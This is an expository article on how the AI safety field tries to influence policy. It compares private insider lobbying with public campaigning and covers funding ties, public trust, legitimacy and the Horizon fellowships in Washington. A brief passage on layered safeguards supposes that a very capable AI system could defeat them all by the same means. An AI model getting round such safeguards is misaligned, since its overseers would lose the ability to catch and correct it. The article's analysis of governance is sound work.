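# Closed-door AI safety work, public trust and the role of civil society in AI governance

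## AI safety, civil society and the two routes to influence

The AI safety field consists of the researchers, nonprofits, funders and company teams who work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Its members also try to influence law and policy. For most of the field's history they have done so privately, through officials, legislators' staff and people inside AI companies. Since 2023 some have appealed to the public instead. People in the field disagree about which route works, and about whether the private one loses them the trust of everyone outside the field.

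### The field and its money

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, sorts the feared harms from AI into eight categories. *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) lists dangers including AI-designed chemical weapons, disinformation tailored to each reader, complete human dependence on machines, and artificial minds that people can no longer control. Much of the field cares most about losing control of AI because it could end in human extinction, a danger usually called existential risk, or "x-risk". The systems at issue are frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

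The field developed largely outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago, and until quite recently most academics dismissed its concerns as "very fringe", in the words of an AI professor whom the news publication Transformer interviewed for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Safety researchers now work at AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, government testing institutes, and a growing number of computer science departments.

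US federal agencies have shown little interest in this research, so the nonprofits depend on private donations, above all from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The technology news site TNW puts Coefficient's total giving since 2014, across all causes, at about $7 billion, overwhelmingly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A single grant can be large enough to sustain an organisation. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone. The publication Transformer discloses that Coefficient is also its main funder.

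Coefficient has strong ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation. Effective altruists took AI risk seriously before almost any other funders did, and they supplied much of the field's early funding and staff. Many AI safety researchers are not effective altruists, but outsiders have trouble telling the two groups apart.

The overlap with the companies is just as close. For example, the founder and several researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, came from frontier companies. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. That center's founder used to work at OpenAI, now leads safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer, which traced these ties, found that people generally handle them in good faith. It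 also found that the ties create the appearance of a conflict of interest, which matters a good deal for trust.

New philanthropic money may tie civil society groups more closely to the AI companies they oversee. TNW cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together hold roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth of that each year would provide about $37 billion annually for causes of all kinds. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a worry about what happens to oversight when an AI company's workforce becomes the main source of money for the groups that oversee the company.

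### Why the field avoided publicity

Katja Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, gives a useful list of the early reasons in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She asked why people who feared that AI might kill everyone had hardly considered trying to slow it down.

Part of the answer was faith in a technical fix. If a small group of very able people could work out how to build a safe superintelligence, the public had nothing to contribute. Grace was struck by the double standard of colleagues who would spend 15 years on a problem that big, yet thought it hopeless to persuade large numbers of people to hold back. Some considered it practically impossible to convince AI professors of the danger, let alone a sizeable fraction of humanity.

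Another fear was of starting or losing an AI race. Grace summarises an argument by the blogger Scott Alexander that pressure for caution would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, and so let reckless ones take the lead. He added that many AI developers were friends of the safety community, and that their goodwill helped to get safety taken seriously inside their companies. A related worry was that talk of enormously powerful machines would make people want to build them. This had some basis, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. But this is weaker evidence against campaigning than it may seem, because the readers who responded by starting an AI company were technology entrepreneurs, and an appeal to voters or churches would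 reach different people.

The third reason was distrust of mass media and mass politics, which effective altruists supported with a theory of how ideas spread. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, a 2017 post on the thinking of the Centre for Effective Altruism, ranks ways of communicating by how much of an idea's nuance survives. The criteria are how many ideas a channel can carry, how deeply it can treat them, whether the audience can give feedback, and whether the setting encourages people to change their minds. A long private conversation does well on all four, while a political quarrel on Twitter fails them all. The post's main example is "earning to give", the idea that some people do most good by taking a well-paid job and donating the proceeds. Its promoters gave newspapers simplified versions and got headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

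The post also borrows a model in which publicity can do lasting damage. If more people hear of an idea without coming to like it, adoption may rise at first while the number of people who could ever be won over falls. The Centre's *Models of Community Building* accordingly favours conversation, local groups and careful research pieces over mass media. None of this was specifically about AI, and a few bad headlines do not establish how often publicity backfires. But the same people and donors were involved in both communities, and similar reasoning appears in AI safety. In *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo*, an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, a campaigner recalls the old rationale for leaving the public out, which was that ordinary people would not understand the subject, or would think they did and misdirect the effort.

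### The turn of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people had used the kind of system that those in the field had worried about in private. Two short documents then made that worry public.

The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one quickly. They also argued that decisions about whether to automate away jobs or risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The letter has collected 31,810 signatures. Three weeks after it appeared, the institute published a paper of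 policy recommendations.

The second document was a single sentence, published by the Center for AI Safety on 30 May. It stated that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. According to the preamble, the statement was meant to make it easier to voice such concerns and to "open up discussion" (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*).

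Executives of the major AI companies stayed away from the March letter, which demanded something the companies did not want, but signed the May statement, which demanded nothing specific. The statement drew both attention and suspicion. On the day of its release, the Los Angeles Times quoted the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who called the center's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected to AI executives' own calls for regulation. The newspaper noted that Facebook had once asked for regulation and so gained a say in writing the laws. Its columnist Brian Merchant had already argued that talk of doom served as marketing for someone in the position of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Such remarks reflect a fear of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they were meant to restrain.

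MIRI changed course that year. It had done technical research for two decades, and its leaders now judged that research very unlikely to succeed in time. In *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, its new chief executive listed three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, communication with a broad audience, and continued research. He expected the first two to take priority.

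### Insider work and public campaigning

Insider work, often called the "inside game" by people in the field, means influencing policy through private contact with officials, legislators' staff or companies, or by working for them. In a hypothetical case, a researcher who has tested a new model sends a technology minister's adviser a four-page memo recommending that the government require such tests before release. The adviser finds it useful, and two of its paragraphs appear, reworded, in a consultation paper. Hardly anyone outside the ministry learns that the memo existed. The memo influences the paper because the adviser believes that the researcher is competent and will be discreet.

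Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with tangible results, including transparency rules in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act. President Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to soften and delay its act. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much insiders contributed to the original gains, because good insider work leaves few traces.

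Public campaigning, or the "outside game", means influencing policy by changing what the public thinks, demands and votes on. Petitions are the plainest example. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute began collecting signatures for a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement has 134,015 signatures so far. Anyone can read the demand and argue with it. A legislator who receives a petition like this will ask how many of the signatories live in the district and whether they care enough to vote on the issue.

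In practice, some groups use both routes. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US after the pause letter. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*, she says the group educates the public and elected officials and organises grassroots lobbying for a treaty to pause frontier AI. Its volunteers' briefings to members of Congress may be as private as those of the researcher with the memo, but the group has already published its demand, and the volunteers can claim to speak for other voters. MIRI came to a similar mix from the closed-door route. In its 2024 communications strategy, it promised to "shatter" the bounds of acceptable debate but named policymakers as its main audience. In February 2026 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, met Senator Bernie Sanders at their offices in Berkeley.

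It is more useful to ask whether an outsider could find out what the group requested than to ask where it met, which reveals little. It is also useful to ask whether the group's influence comes from what it knows or from the people it can mobilise.

### What civil society can do

Civil society means organised groups that are neither state nor business, such as unions, churches, charities, rights groups, parents' groups and campaigns. Most AI safety nonprofits fit this definition, but unlike unions and churches, many have staff and donors rather than members, which limits whom they can claim to represent.

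Such groups can, first, represent the people a technology affects in decisions about its governance. Transformer lists some of those who already feel the effects of AI most directly, including new graduates in a disordered job market, women humiliated by fake sexual images, and content moderators in Nairobi who are exposed to traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. These people are also among the least present in the AI safety field. Groups that organise them can give officials evidence they would otherwise lack, because a laboratory test of a model shows little about what happens in a school or a call centre a year after release.

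Civil society groups also compare companies' promises with their conduct, read the drafts that officials circulate, and publish what they find. This work depends on independence from the companies and officials they monitor, so the field's sources of funding matter. Where a law gives them grounds, these groups can sue, and a court can order a company to hand over documents or change a practice without waiting for a majority in parliament.

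Finally, they mobilise people, as voters and in other roles. Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI clauses in their contracts, and residents have protested against data centres. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, cited the climate movement to Transformer as an example, because its members lobby as shareholders, run local campaigns and elect sympathetic candidates. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK prefers the example of British abolitionism, which combined lobbying lawmakers with a popular campaign. It took twenty years from the founding of the abolition committee in 1787 to ban the slave trade and about thirty more to end slavery itself, a discouraging timetable for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

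### Trust, support, salience and legitimacy

Arguments about closed-door work often run together four different things.

Public trust is people's willingness to believe that an actor is competent and honest about its motives. People can think a researcher is brilliant and still suspect a hidden purpose, and the AI safety field is exposed to this doubt. Transformer reports that Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, observed in a survey of 17 AI safety experts that for outsiders "it’s difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations" when these tend to produce the same results as deliberate power-seeking.

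In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, 72% of respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023, according to Transformer. This is some evidence of public support for regulation in general, but weaker evidence of support for any particular bill, and it doesn't show whom people would trust to write one.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, not which side they take. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in 2023 in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. Transformer notes that in a 2025 poll for the research group Seismic, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Both results can be true because people will agree with an alarming statement in a poll and then vote on rents or wages, and legislators know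 this.

A decision is legitimate when people with the authority to make it have followed a procedure that even the losers have reason to accept. The pause letter's complaint about unelected technology leaders concerns legitimacy, and it would hold even if those leaders chose wisely. The same complaint can also be made about unelected safety researchers who shape a rule in private, although an elected legislature partly remedies this by debating and passing the rule.

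Any of these can exist without the others. A parliament can pass a legitimate law that few people care about, and a voter can want AI companies tested while distrusting the person who proposes the tests.

The dispute over the two routes therefore raises two questions. The first is whether closed-door work lowers trust. Many people may never have noticed the field. Akshyae Singh, who trains content creators to explain AI risk, told Transformer that the usual response outside Silicon Valley and Washington is "Who are you guys?" Any damage may therefore begin among the politicians, journalists and activists who do notice, and spread from there. The second question is whether effective governance needs broad public support, or whether competent rules, adopted quietly by those with the authority to do so, can survive a change of government and a well-funded industry that wants them repealed.

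## The arguments for and against working behind closed doors

### Motives that outsiders cannot check

*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024), written while Richard Ngo was working at OpenAI, describes the trust problem in general terms. It calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to do things that greatly increase their power, whatever their intentions. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, and try to shape the values that AI systems acquire. When hiring and awarding grants, they favour people who share their worries. They also withhold research and model weights, and recruit students, some of them still in high school.

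Anyone who gets things done seeks some power. Ngo thought the AI safety community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do, because it judges actions by their consequences, believes time is short and draws on a narrow elite.

Ngo argues that stated motives are hard to trust, because a group that wanted to rule humanity would raise money and place friends in government, and so would a group that wanted to protect it. People know that those who want power usually have a good argument ready, so they judge a proposal partly by who would gain from it. They will therefore resist the AI safety community even when its arguments are sound. His examples of this resistance include attacks on billionaire philanthropy, press coverage with a conspiratorial slant, and the rise of an accelerationist movement around open-source AI. He expected the struggle to get harder as more people saw the value of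 controlling AI, since some of them would be extremely good at gaining that control.

His main remedy was legitimacy. Work that informs the public or keeps power from concentrating looks much less like a power grab. He also advised people to stop seeing it as their job to "ensure" a good outcome, because anyone who thinks that way will try to control others.

Ngo's comparison with other advocacy groups rests on impressions rather than measurements. Environmentalists who want to reorganise whole economies also seek considerable power. A researcher who urges a government to restrict AI may gain little power personally, but most proposals for safety testing would let people from the field decide which models a company may release, since few others know how to run the tests.

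The bigger gap is that very little on Ngo's list is secret. Coefficient Giving announces how much it spends, and anyone can look up where people used to work. If Ngo is right, a group could publish every memo it sends to a minister and still face most of the suspicion, because its money would come from the same couple and its staff from the same circle. A union that is funded by its members' dues and bargains with a minister in private may well be trusted more than a think tank that publishes all its letters but depends on one donor's grants.

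Privacy also does harm by depriving outsiders of evidence that could clear an honest group. A published memo lets a suspicious reader check whether the group asked for what it claims to want, though it doesn't prove good motives.

Going public does not remove the problem either, because a movement that can punish politicians at elections is also a bid for power. A reviewer who later returned to Ngo's post gave it a score of zero on different grounds. The reviewer argued that any issue that becomes prominent in the United States also becomes partisan, and that advice to be more open does not offer a way to avoid this.

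### What seventeen experts regretted

Ngo had already made the argument in an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024). Euan McLean, a communications specialist at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, conducted 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He started from a standard list of questions, the last of which was whether the field had made any big mistakes, and adjusted them as he went along.

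Nine of the 17 thought that the field had relied too much on abstract theory, and eight called it too insular, though mostly for reasons other than closed-door lobbying. Two regretted that it had dismissed AI ethics, the study of present harms such as discrimination. Others wanted more contact with universities, more respect for the social sciences, or less jargon such as "p(doom)", shorthand for someone's estimate of the odds of catastrophe. The researcher Ajeya Cotra complained of secrecy about research results. A group that hides its findings gets no criticism from people with other views, and she suspected that the field had little worth hiding.

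Only two people, Ngo and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, talked about private deals. Elmore condemned the hope of solving the problem through "elite shady back-room deals", such as getting into powerful positions at AI companies to influence the first very capable systems. Three people told McLean that the field had long underrated public outreach and legislation.

McLean warned his readers to take the results lightly. He chose people for variety of opinion and background, seniority and ease of contact, so they aren't a statistically representative sample of the field. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several respondents criticised MIRI. Everyone he approached accepted at least to some degree that AI might cause an existential catastrophe. He also didn't raise every topic with everyone, so the eight are a minimum and the other nine may agree with them. Even with better sampling, insiders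 could only report what they themselves regret, which is poor evidence of what outsiders think of them.

In the interviews, the AI researcher David Krueger made a point that bears on whether quietly made rules can last. He observed that people widely ignore some laws, such as speed limits, because they see them as only partly legitimate. He expected strong pressure to use AI for ever more purposes, and thought rules against certain uses would be very hard to enforce unless social norms changed with them. Such rules can fail because people ignore them, even if no hostile government repeals them.

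### The case for going to the public

Elmore had argued in 2023 that ChatGPT had removed the excuse for working privately. She accepted that private work had been the only practical kind while most people thought of AI risk as science fiction. She cited an August 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov in which 82% of American adults wanted to go slowly and deliberately with AI, and the same share thought that technology executives couldn't regulate themselves.

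Elmore also argued that public pressure gives politicians and researchers more leverage. A politician who hears from worried constituents can concede less to industry lobbyists, and researchers who need a company's permission to test its models could bargain harder if the public were demanding the tests. She pointed to animal welfare as an example to follow, where one group attacks the meat producer Tyson Foods on social media while another praises Tyson for investing in meat substitutes. She thought AI safety had groups like the second but almost none like the first.

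She also gave a reason to think that insider work lowers trust. Most people find it odd to help build a dangerous technology in order to protect everyone from it, so they may decide that safety researchers at AI companies are insincere or seeking regulatory capture. This is plausible, though her evidence was mostly her own experience. The mechanism also has nothing to do with closed doors, because people are confused by where the researchers work, which is public knowledge.

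Elmore answered complaints that campaigners' demands were too crude by saying that advocates should convey the spirit of a law and leave the exact wording to legislators. She chose "pause" as her demand because it is short and hard to misread. She did worry about party politics, and wrote that if Donald Trump called for a pause, his opponents might turn against the idea overnight. She expected AI to become political anyway and hoped that a broad coalition would soften the effect.

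Her polls measure whether people agree, but not how much they care about the issue. Her historical examples, which include abolition, votes for women and the American prohibition of alcohol, are successes chosen in hindsight. A mass movement won prohibition, but the country repealed it after 13 years, which shows that broad support for a law when it passes may not last.

Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI, argued in 2026 that politicians have to notice the issue, learn about it and come to care about it before they act. He thinks most AI policy groups behave as if getting politicians to care were the hard part, so they guard their respectability and avoid the word "extinction". He considers it the easiest part because people already want to stay alive, and he says the main obstacle is that most politicians have never heard the argument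 about extinction risk. As evidence, he cites the more than a hundred British lawmakers who backed ControlAI's campaign after little more than a year of briefings.

Critics replied that a lawmaker risks almost nothing by signing a general statement, while passing a law that takes a great deal of money away from companies requires people who believe in it enough to fight for it. Alfour answered that he wants a series of public commitments, each harder than the last. The plan is reasonable, but in proposing it he concedes that the early steps prove little. He also asked readers who raised such objections to consider why they were looking for reasons to discount his results. That makes his theory hard to disprove, because he can count any doubt about it as another case of avoidance.

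Alfour also makes a moral argument, which would hold even if the practical one failed: someone who advises a government on AI and privately thinks that AI might kill everyone ought to tell the government so. Alfour objects to advisers who gain access to officials and then withhold what they believe, not to private meetings. ControlAI's own briefings are mostly private conversations.

### Political will and the number of advocates

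Charbel-Raphael (2026), a co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that another advocate currently does more good than another researcher. AI companies have not adopted safety measures that everyone in the field already knows about. In ratings by the organisation SaferAI, the best company scored 35%, while an imaginary company that combined the best practices of all the companies would have scored 59%. Competition discourages companies from doing more, so governments have to make them. Governments don't, he argues, because most of the 100 to 1,000 people with the greatest influence on AI policy have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

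That estimate of 100 to 1,000 people comes from Charbel-Raphael's own meetings, and he notes that he runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy. For evidence that is easier to check, he searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. "Takeover" appeared in one and "superintelligence" in 15. A reader then had an AI model search the same submissions by meaning instead of exact words, and it found that 108 (7%) raised loss of control or something close to it. Charbel-Raphael accepted that his search had been too narrow, but maintained that fewer than 1% discuss extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

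Some officials have heard the argument and rejected it. The policy analyst Dean Ball reported after the AI summit in Delhi that people in international policy circles consider talk of very powerful AI slightly disreputable, because they associate it with American imperialism. If he is right, more briefings by the same people would achieve little. Charbel-Raphael replies that distrust of the people making the argument is a reason to find advocates with no ties to American companies. That is sensible, but it means that distrust is an obstacle as well as ignorance.

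To show that the field neglects advocacy, he cites *An Activist View of AI Governance* (Green-Lowe, 2025), which reports about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that most of the field's institutional donors had declined to fund. He looked through websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted people by job title, counting fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and communications directors and government relations staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups, which gave totals of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates.

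Green-Lowe excluded government employees, technical researchers, the 22 staff of Epoch AI and his own staff of ten. These choices affect the ratio of researchers to advocates, but not enormously. Adding his own staff as advocates lowers it to about 3.1. Adding Epoch's staff instead, as researchers, raises it to about 4.0. His own rough allowance for researchers who also do some advocacy gives about 2.8. The count is hard to check because he shares the list of names only on request.

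The ratio is harder to interpret. Green-Lowe compares research without advocacy to a building site with more surveyors than carpenters, but the comparison doesn't establish how much another advocate would achieve. The ratio also doesn't help in choosing between insider work and public campaigning, because a lobbyist who meets Senate staff in private and a press officer both count as advocates. The field could balance the numbers by hiring 150 more lobbyists and still be unknown to the public.

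Green-Lowe kept the list private partly because some organisations on it try hard to look like ordinary think tanks, although catastrophic AI risk appears to be their main concern. He thinks this disguise fails either way, because politicians who believe it have no particular reason to call the group in an AI emergency, and those who see through it know that the group has misled them.

Charbel-Raphael gives an example of similar caution. About ten civil society groups, most of which had publicly called for "red lines" on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. It named no risks, because the groups feared that officials who disagreed about a risk would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent in its own text. This kind of concealment seems more dangerous to trust than a closed meeting, because officials expect people to talk to them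 in confidence but don't expect to learn later that an adviser deliberately left out their main concern.

### Leicht's case against a movement

The fullest argument against public campaigning is *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025 by the policy writer Anton Leicht. Leicht assumes that few people will ever march over loss of control, so organisers would have to recruit people worried about their jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and unite them behind very simple claims.

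Leicht doubts that such a movement could ask for the right things. Researchers don't yet know which policies will work, and the answer changes with factors such as the strength of Chinese models and how computing power is split between training models and running them. A movement formed in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now have an unworkable demand. Experts can drop an idea quickly, but a movement's members tend to experience a change of aim as betrayal. His example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with many different grievances behind one demand and couldn't redirect them to another.

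Road safety campaigners had an advantage, he adds, because everyone could see from the number of deaths whether they were succeeding, but nobody can count extinctions avoided. That feedback let them move from seat belts to car design to speed limits. In AI safety, some apparent victories might even be harmful, such as companies keeping their most advanced models for internal use instead of releasing them.

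This is a strong argument against campaigning for a particular technical threshold. It is weaker against a demand like "no release without an independent test", which would still apply after most changes in how companies build AI. A movement could also ask for a regulator with the power to revise the rules. Movements can also change their demands, though experts wouldn't necessarily get to choose the new ones. Much of Brexit's Leave coalition, for example, later regrouped around immigration behind the same leader, complaining that elites had thwarted the original project.

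Leicht also expects other causes to capture the movement. Legislators can satisfy a vague wish for "AI regulation" with measures that do nothing about severe risks, and general hostility to technology companies is easier to organise around than the details of AI safety. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that this was a kind of "anti-politics". He argued that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that organised constituencies will shape the result. The two men differ mainly about what would happen without a movement. A coalition that wins a popular but useless law does real damage if experts working quietly would otherwise have won an effective one, but little if they would have won nothing.

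His third worry is astroturfing, which means presenting a campaign organised and paid for by a few as spontaneous public feeling. Five thousand angry voters matter to a politician mainly as a sign that many others feel the same way. If a donor recruited them, they are not good evidence of that, and opponents can use the recruitment to discredit people who were angry without it. Leicht believes the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 against a ban on state AI laws depended on senators thinking the opposition was genuine.

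That is a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and Leicht's own account contains some evidence against it. PauseAI took part in the opposition, but Leicht says it did no harm because its contribution was tiny beside the campaign led by the Trump ally Steve Bannon. A small organised group evidently doesn't spoil a large popular opposition by joining it. He also reports that senior administration officials already dismiss much of the advice they can trace to the field's main donors. That problem comes from the funding, and it affects a think tank's briefing paper as much as a demonstration.

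Finally, Leicht fears for the reputation of AI safety experts. He argues that so few people know anything about the field that its most visible members will define it for everyone else, and opponents will exploit every mistake. He points to the damage the field suffered from the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist donor. A smaller case also fits his argument. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced in which Sherman told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. He later said he regretted the language.

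Leicht accepts that confrontational activists can help moderates, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect, if the public can tell the two apart. He thinks people won't be able to when the same donors fund both. Elmore had watched radical vegans make institutions more welcoming to more moderate campaigners, and thought the danger of guilt by association shrinks as more people form their own views of AI. Both think confrontational activists can help moderates, but they disagree about how much distance there would be between the groups.

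Sherman objected to Leicht's essay on moral grounds as well. He wrote that no small circle in San Francisco has the right to decide who hears about a danger to their children. But Leicht objects to building a movement for people, not to people becoming worried and organising themselves. The two are hard to tell apart, since unions and churches also needed organisers and money to start. One test might be whether the members could replace the leaders, or keep the group alive if its largest donor left.

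Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material, and he suggests that workers and artists could have similar groups. Such groups would be harder for other causes to capture, and a scandal in one would do less harm to AI safety organisations because the public wouldn't see the group as part of AI safety. They would still provide "cloud cover and political muscle".

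Leicht's proposal runs into his own objection. If a safety donor funded an artists' group because its campaigns also served a safety agenda, and the group's supporters didn't know this, a journalist who found out could reasonably call it astroturfing, and the secrecy would make the story worse. Narrow groups avoid this problem only if they really belong to their members and are open about who funds them. Leicht told Transformer that he had no solution to the underlying difficulty, which he described as "a huge epistemic gap" between people who think they are on the inside and everyone else.

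### Trust with a few officials

Leicht's essay explains why campaigning might fail. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel-Raphael (2026) makes the positive case for private work. He published it only weeks before his essay on political will.

In France, he argues, the executive makes most of the decisions about AI that the EU has not already made. The same is true of the G7, the OECD and most other international bodies. Perhaps three or four people in a given government matter, and they all know one another. They have no time for lobbyists with prepared speeches, but they listen to people who help them. He therefore recommends that the adviser start as a "useful assistant" who finds out what an official is working on that month, sends a short note about it and makes introductions, even on subjects of little importance to the adviser. Months later, when the official has a question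 closer to the adviser's real concern, the official already trusts the adviser enough to ask. A clumsy first pitch or a leak could permanently end the adviser's access.

He does not present this as a universal rule. In Britain, prime ministers come from Parliament and backbenchers can force a government to act, so briefing many lawmakers makes more sense there. He claims no experience of the United States.

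He also concedes the main weakness, which is that such access depends on who is in the minister's office this year and will probably vanish on election day. Legislatures and public pressure are slower but don't depend on one friendly adviser. Charbel-Raphael wrote in an earlier draft that the general public has no power, but he withdrew the remark. He now points out that child safety dominates the AI agenda in several countries mostly because voters care about it, not because experts put it first. He takes opinion polls into his private meetings to show advisers that they can support a measure without political risk. His insider work would therefore be harder without public support.

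A commenter on *The invisible side of AI governance* argued that invisible work has no "correction loop", a problem the piece had not addressed. When a public campaign goes wrong, people criticise it and the campaigners' reputations suffer. If a private adviser gives poor advice to one of the few officials who matter, that official may stop listening to anyone from the field, and others in the field may never learn why. Alfour objected to how insiders measure success. Charbel-Raphael counts how often official documents adopt CeSIA's recommendations, but officials tend to adopt language they already found acceptable, so a high count may show only that the adviser recommended what officials would have done anyway.

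Part of this disagreement is about technology. Insiders usually hope to add safeguards one at a time. Suppose that a company has three, and each fails to stop a dangerous system one time in five. If they fail independently, all three fail together less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008), so each safeguard that insiders secure privately is worth having. If a very capable system can defeat all of them by the same means, they fail together 20% of the time, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. People who expect the safeguards to fail together have good reason to think that incremental insider work is too little, and to want the public to demand something much larger. Charbel-Raphael acknowledges the problem but thinks that layered safeguards are probably unavoidable, and that some of them could at least catch a system misbehaving and so create political will.

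An outsider might also see the "useful assistant" as Ngo would predict, as someone who does favours now to have influence later. Charbel-Raphael says that advisers must eventually state what they believe, or they become sycophants. Advisory groups could go further, with little downside, by publishing who funds them, which officials they meet and what they broadly want. They could still keep a particular memo confidential, so an official who needs a discreet reader for a draft would lose nothing.

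### Five claims that events can test

Neither side has much evidence beyond examples that suit it, but between them they make five claims that can be checked against the record since 2023.

1. Secrecy breeds suspicion. If this is right, critics should object to hidden meetings and hidden aims, and groups that disclose them should fare better. If critics go after groups whose meetings and aims were already public, then money and personal ties are the likelier cause.

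2. Insider gains are fragile without public backing. The way to check is to see what happened to privately won measures after a change of government or an industry campaign against them. The comparison has to include measures that did have public support, because those can fall too.

3. Broad coalitions dilute the aim. The final text of a law or a coalition's demands should show this. Provisions against severe harm would disappear or weaken as more partners joined, while provisions on more popular subjects remained.

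4. Organised support loses credibility. Opponents will always allege astroturfing, so the allegation alone proves nothing. A convincing case would be one in which legislators learned who had paid for a campaign and then gave it less weight.

5. The two routes help each other. It isn't enough that insiders and campaigners were active at the same time. There should be signs that officials conceded more to insiders because of pressure from outside, or that campaigners succeeded with a proposal that insiders had prepared.

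## Insider access in Washington, 2023 to 2026

Congress employs few people who understand AI, and outside organisations have long helped by paying for experts to work there for a year or two. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and TechCongress both run such programmes. In 2021 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) started its own for AI and biosecurity, which in 2023 drew press coverage to the AI safety field's insider work.

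### How the Horizon fellowships worked

Open Philanthropy offered its first fellowship applicants placements in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. It told those headed for congressional offices that they would help draft legislation and educate members about technology. It put the total cost of the 2022 cohort at $2,869,940. All 15 finalists found a host, according to *Technology Policy Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy's page for the next year's applicants.

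Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had briefly been a contractor at OpenAI, ran the scheme. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said he had run it independently from the start, and that Open Philanthropy housed it only because he had no legal entity of his own. After one round he moved it to a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped launch with grants.

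Horizon selects the fellows and gives them about ten weeks of part-time training in how Washington works. They then talk to possible hosts, and either side can say no. After a match, Horizon pays the fellow, and the fellow and the host decide what the work will be. In 2023, most fellows were paid $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000. A donor who wanted to steer policy through this arrangement would have a better opportunity when fellows are selected than after they reach a senator's office, where the donor would have little control.

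Early documents suggest that Open Philanthropy cared about that choice. In its launch announcement, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, it said it wanted to grow the community of people working where US policy meets its "longtermism-motivated" grants. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. The organisers confirmed in an online discussion, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, that applicants had to explain how their plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals.

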